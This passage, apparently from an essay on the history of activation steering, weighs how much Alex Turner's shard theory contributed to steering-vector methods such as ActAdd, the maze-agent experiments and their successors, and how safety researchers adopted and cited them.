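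That route is shorter than it looks. A researcher in the discussion of the GPT-2-XL write-up remarked that simple averaging is more or less one step of gradient descent, and for a linear probe this is exactly true. Suppose a probe gives the probability that an answer is true as

P = 1/(1 + e^-(w · h))

where h is the activations and w the probe's weights. If training starts with w at zero, P is 1/2 for every answer. With N true and N false answers, the first step of gradient descent at learning rate η changes the weights by

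Δw = η Σ (y_i - 1/2) h_i = (ηN/2)(μ_true - μ_false)

where y_i is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and each μ is the average of h over one group. The first step therefore points exactly along the difference of averages. By 2022 many researchers were training probes, and anyone who wondered whether a probe's direction could also change the output was close to steering with a difference in activations.

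The same researcher thought that Turner's team had adapted well-explored ideas to a use they cared about. In his view, it makes little difference whether you learn a direction or compute it by averaging, edit weights or activations, or work with images or text. These differences matter more than he thought. ActAdd needs only two short prompts and a few forward passes, whereas task arithmetic requires finetuning, and the Gemini and AxBench results show that methods of finding a direction can differ greatly in how well they steer. But researchers who see methods as versions of one idea tend to try the missing versions, so his opinion is a sign that somebody would have tried this one. Another reader pointed to a method from October 2022 that used a small network to produce steering vectors for the middle of an image generator.

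The best reply in defence of shard theory is that ideas look obvious in hindsight. Turner recalls that many of his colleagues were incredulous when he predicted that the method would work on language models. If experts expect an experiment to fail, it may not be run for years, even if anyone could have thought of it. This is a good argument that shard theory mattered in the first half of 2023, but Li's group weren't deterred, and their results would have convinced the sceptics just as well.

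Two narrower discoveries depended more on Turner's group. The first was making a steering vector from a single pair of prompts in ordinary English, without labelled data. Other researchers might not have found this method for some time, because anyone with a few hundred examples can average them and usually get a more reliable vector. The second was steering a small agent, trained only by reinforcement learning, towards or away from one of its goals. Li's group and Zou's both worked with language models, where the practical demand was. Zou's group did steer language models to seek power less in text-based games, but this came after the maze results, and they knew of Turner's work. Without a theory that predicted several goals inside one small maze agent, there was little reason to look for a vector that would weaken one of them. The case that shard theory was needed is strongest for this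 maze experiment, though it is the one later researchers have used least.

### Would it have happened as early?

For language models, the delay would probably have been short. If Li's group worked independently, the first public demonstration of this kind on a model generating free-form text would have come at most five weeks later, or about three months later counting from the maze write-up.

This estimate depends heavily on one group. Zou and colleagues knew about ActAdd, so the date of their paper doesn't show when they would have tried steering without it. Suppose, as a rough guess, that there is a 90% chance that Li's group owed nothing to Turner's, and that the field would otherwise have waited another year. The expected delay is then

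0.9 × 5 weeks + 0.1 × 52 weeks ≈ 10 weeks

About half of the expected delay comes from the small chance that Li's work wasn't independent. If that chance were 30%, the expected delay would still be only about 19 weeks.

These figures are also based on the assumption that Turner's group would have contributed nothing without shard theory, which probably overstates the theory's importance. Turner would still have been an AI safety researcher who liked quick experiments and had just read about a truth vector, so he might have tried subtracting something from a language model directly. His statement that he wouldn't have tried the maze project is some evidence against this, but he never claimed that he would have left language models alone.

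On the other hand, shard theory may have helped the team persist more than it helped them come up with the first idea. After the cheese vector, several other vectors failed on the maze agent and Turner grew more doubtful about language models, but the team kept going until they found the top-right vector. The cheese vector was largely a curiosity about image-processing networks, and a group with no theory of what they were switching on and off might have treated it as only that. However, new results and related work by others revived Turner's confidence in March, and he didn't credit a theoretical argument.

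### Would safety researchers have adopted it as they did?

Readers on LessWrong greeted the GPT-2-XL results as new in May 2023, although Subramani and colleagues' paper had been public since 2022. One reader called the results the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen and lowered his estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point. He later ranked training on human feedback higher, but kept the write-up in his personal top ten. The forum's editors featured the write-up, and other readers got the method running on LLaMA, built a French vector and added activation additions to a tool for studying small agents.

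Some of the best evidence of the write-up's influence comes from its critics. The researcher who considered the idea well explored also complained that most LessWrong readers wouldn't know about the older work. If he was right, safety researchers had not picked up the method from the machine learning literature, and Turner's group brought it to them. The group had an audience on the forum, striking examples and a procedure that anyone could try in minutes. CAA, one of the main successors, came from a team that included Turner.

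Outside that circle, adoption followed quickly too. In December 2023, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, credited activation steering to Turner, Li and Subramani together, with representation engineering as a similar approach. They wanted to steer towards properties that have no obvious opposite, such as the genre of a story. Their solution was to average the activations over texts with the property and subtract the average over ordinary training text:

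v = μ_target - μ_training

Activations in a language model tend to be offset from zero in a consistent direction, and the subtraction removes this offset. In a test of reducing toxicity in GPT-2 Small, a vector made from loving texts with the subtraction worked better than both the same vector without it and ActAdd's "Love" minus "Hate" vector. Jorgensen and colleagues used ActAdd as a baseline to improve on, but they justified steering by linear representation and did not need shard theory.

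They also improved on function vectors, which Todd and colleagues had introduced in 2023. A function vector makes a model carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital. The simplest version is an average of activations recorded while the model sees examples of the task. Subtracting the general average from it raised accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% in one model. Function vectors came out of research on how models learn from examples in their prompts, which was another reason to add recorded activations to a running model.

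Without Turner's group, safety researchers would still have learned about steering from Li, who announced his results to the same community in June, and from Zou and colleagues, whose large paper covered honesty, power-seeking and other safety topics. They might have thought of it as a tool for making models truthful or as a branch of neuroscience, with more labelled data and fewer pairs of words. The 2025 survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* uses Zou's name for the whole area and defines it by the use of contrasting pairs of inputs to find concepts. Researchers thus kept the idea of a contrast, though some dropped the name Turner's group had given the field.

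Turner thinks the field has given his group too little credit. In 2024, when Anthropic's Golden Gate version of Claude attracted wide attention, he wrote that the maze and GPT-2 papers were under-cited and asked people to cite them. His complaint had some merit, because he recognised very early what a cheese vector might mean for language models and published a usable method before anyone else had shown one to the safety community.

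Some of his claims went further than the record supports. In the same comment, he said he had made his prediction well before anyone had run steering vectors on language models, but Subramani and colleagues had done so in 2022, and his own maze write-up cites them. His later word "(re?)discovered" is more accurate. In *All of TurnTrout's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, he also welcomed an update to Anthropic's paper on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet because it credited his team along with older work on image generators, but then added that the credit had apparently been there all along. Zou et al. and Jorgensen et al. had both cited his group within months.

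Fairer citation would benefit Turner's group more than shard theory. A researcher who cites ActAdd credits a method and the people who popularised it. Shard theory shares in that credit only through whatever it contributed to the group's decision to start the work and keep going. Hardly anyone else had to accept the theory, or even know about it, to adopt the method.
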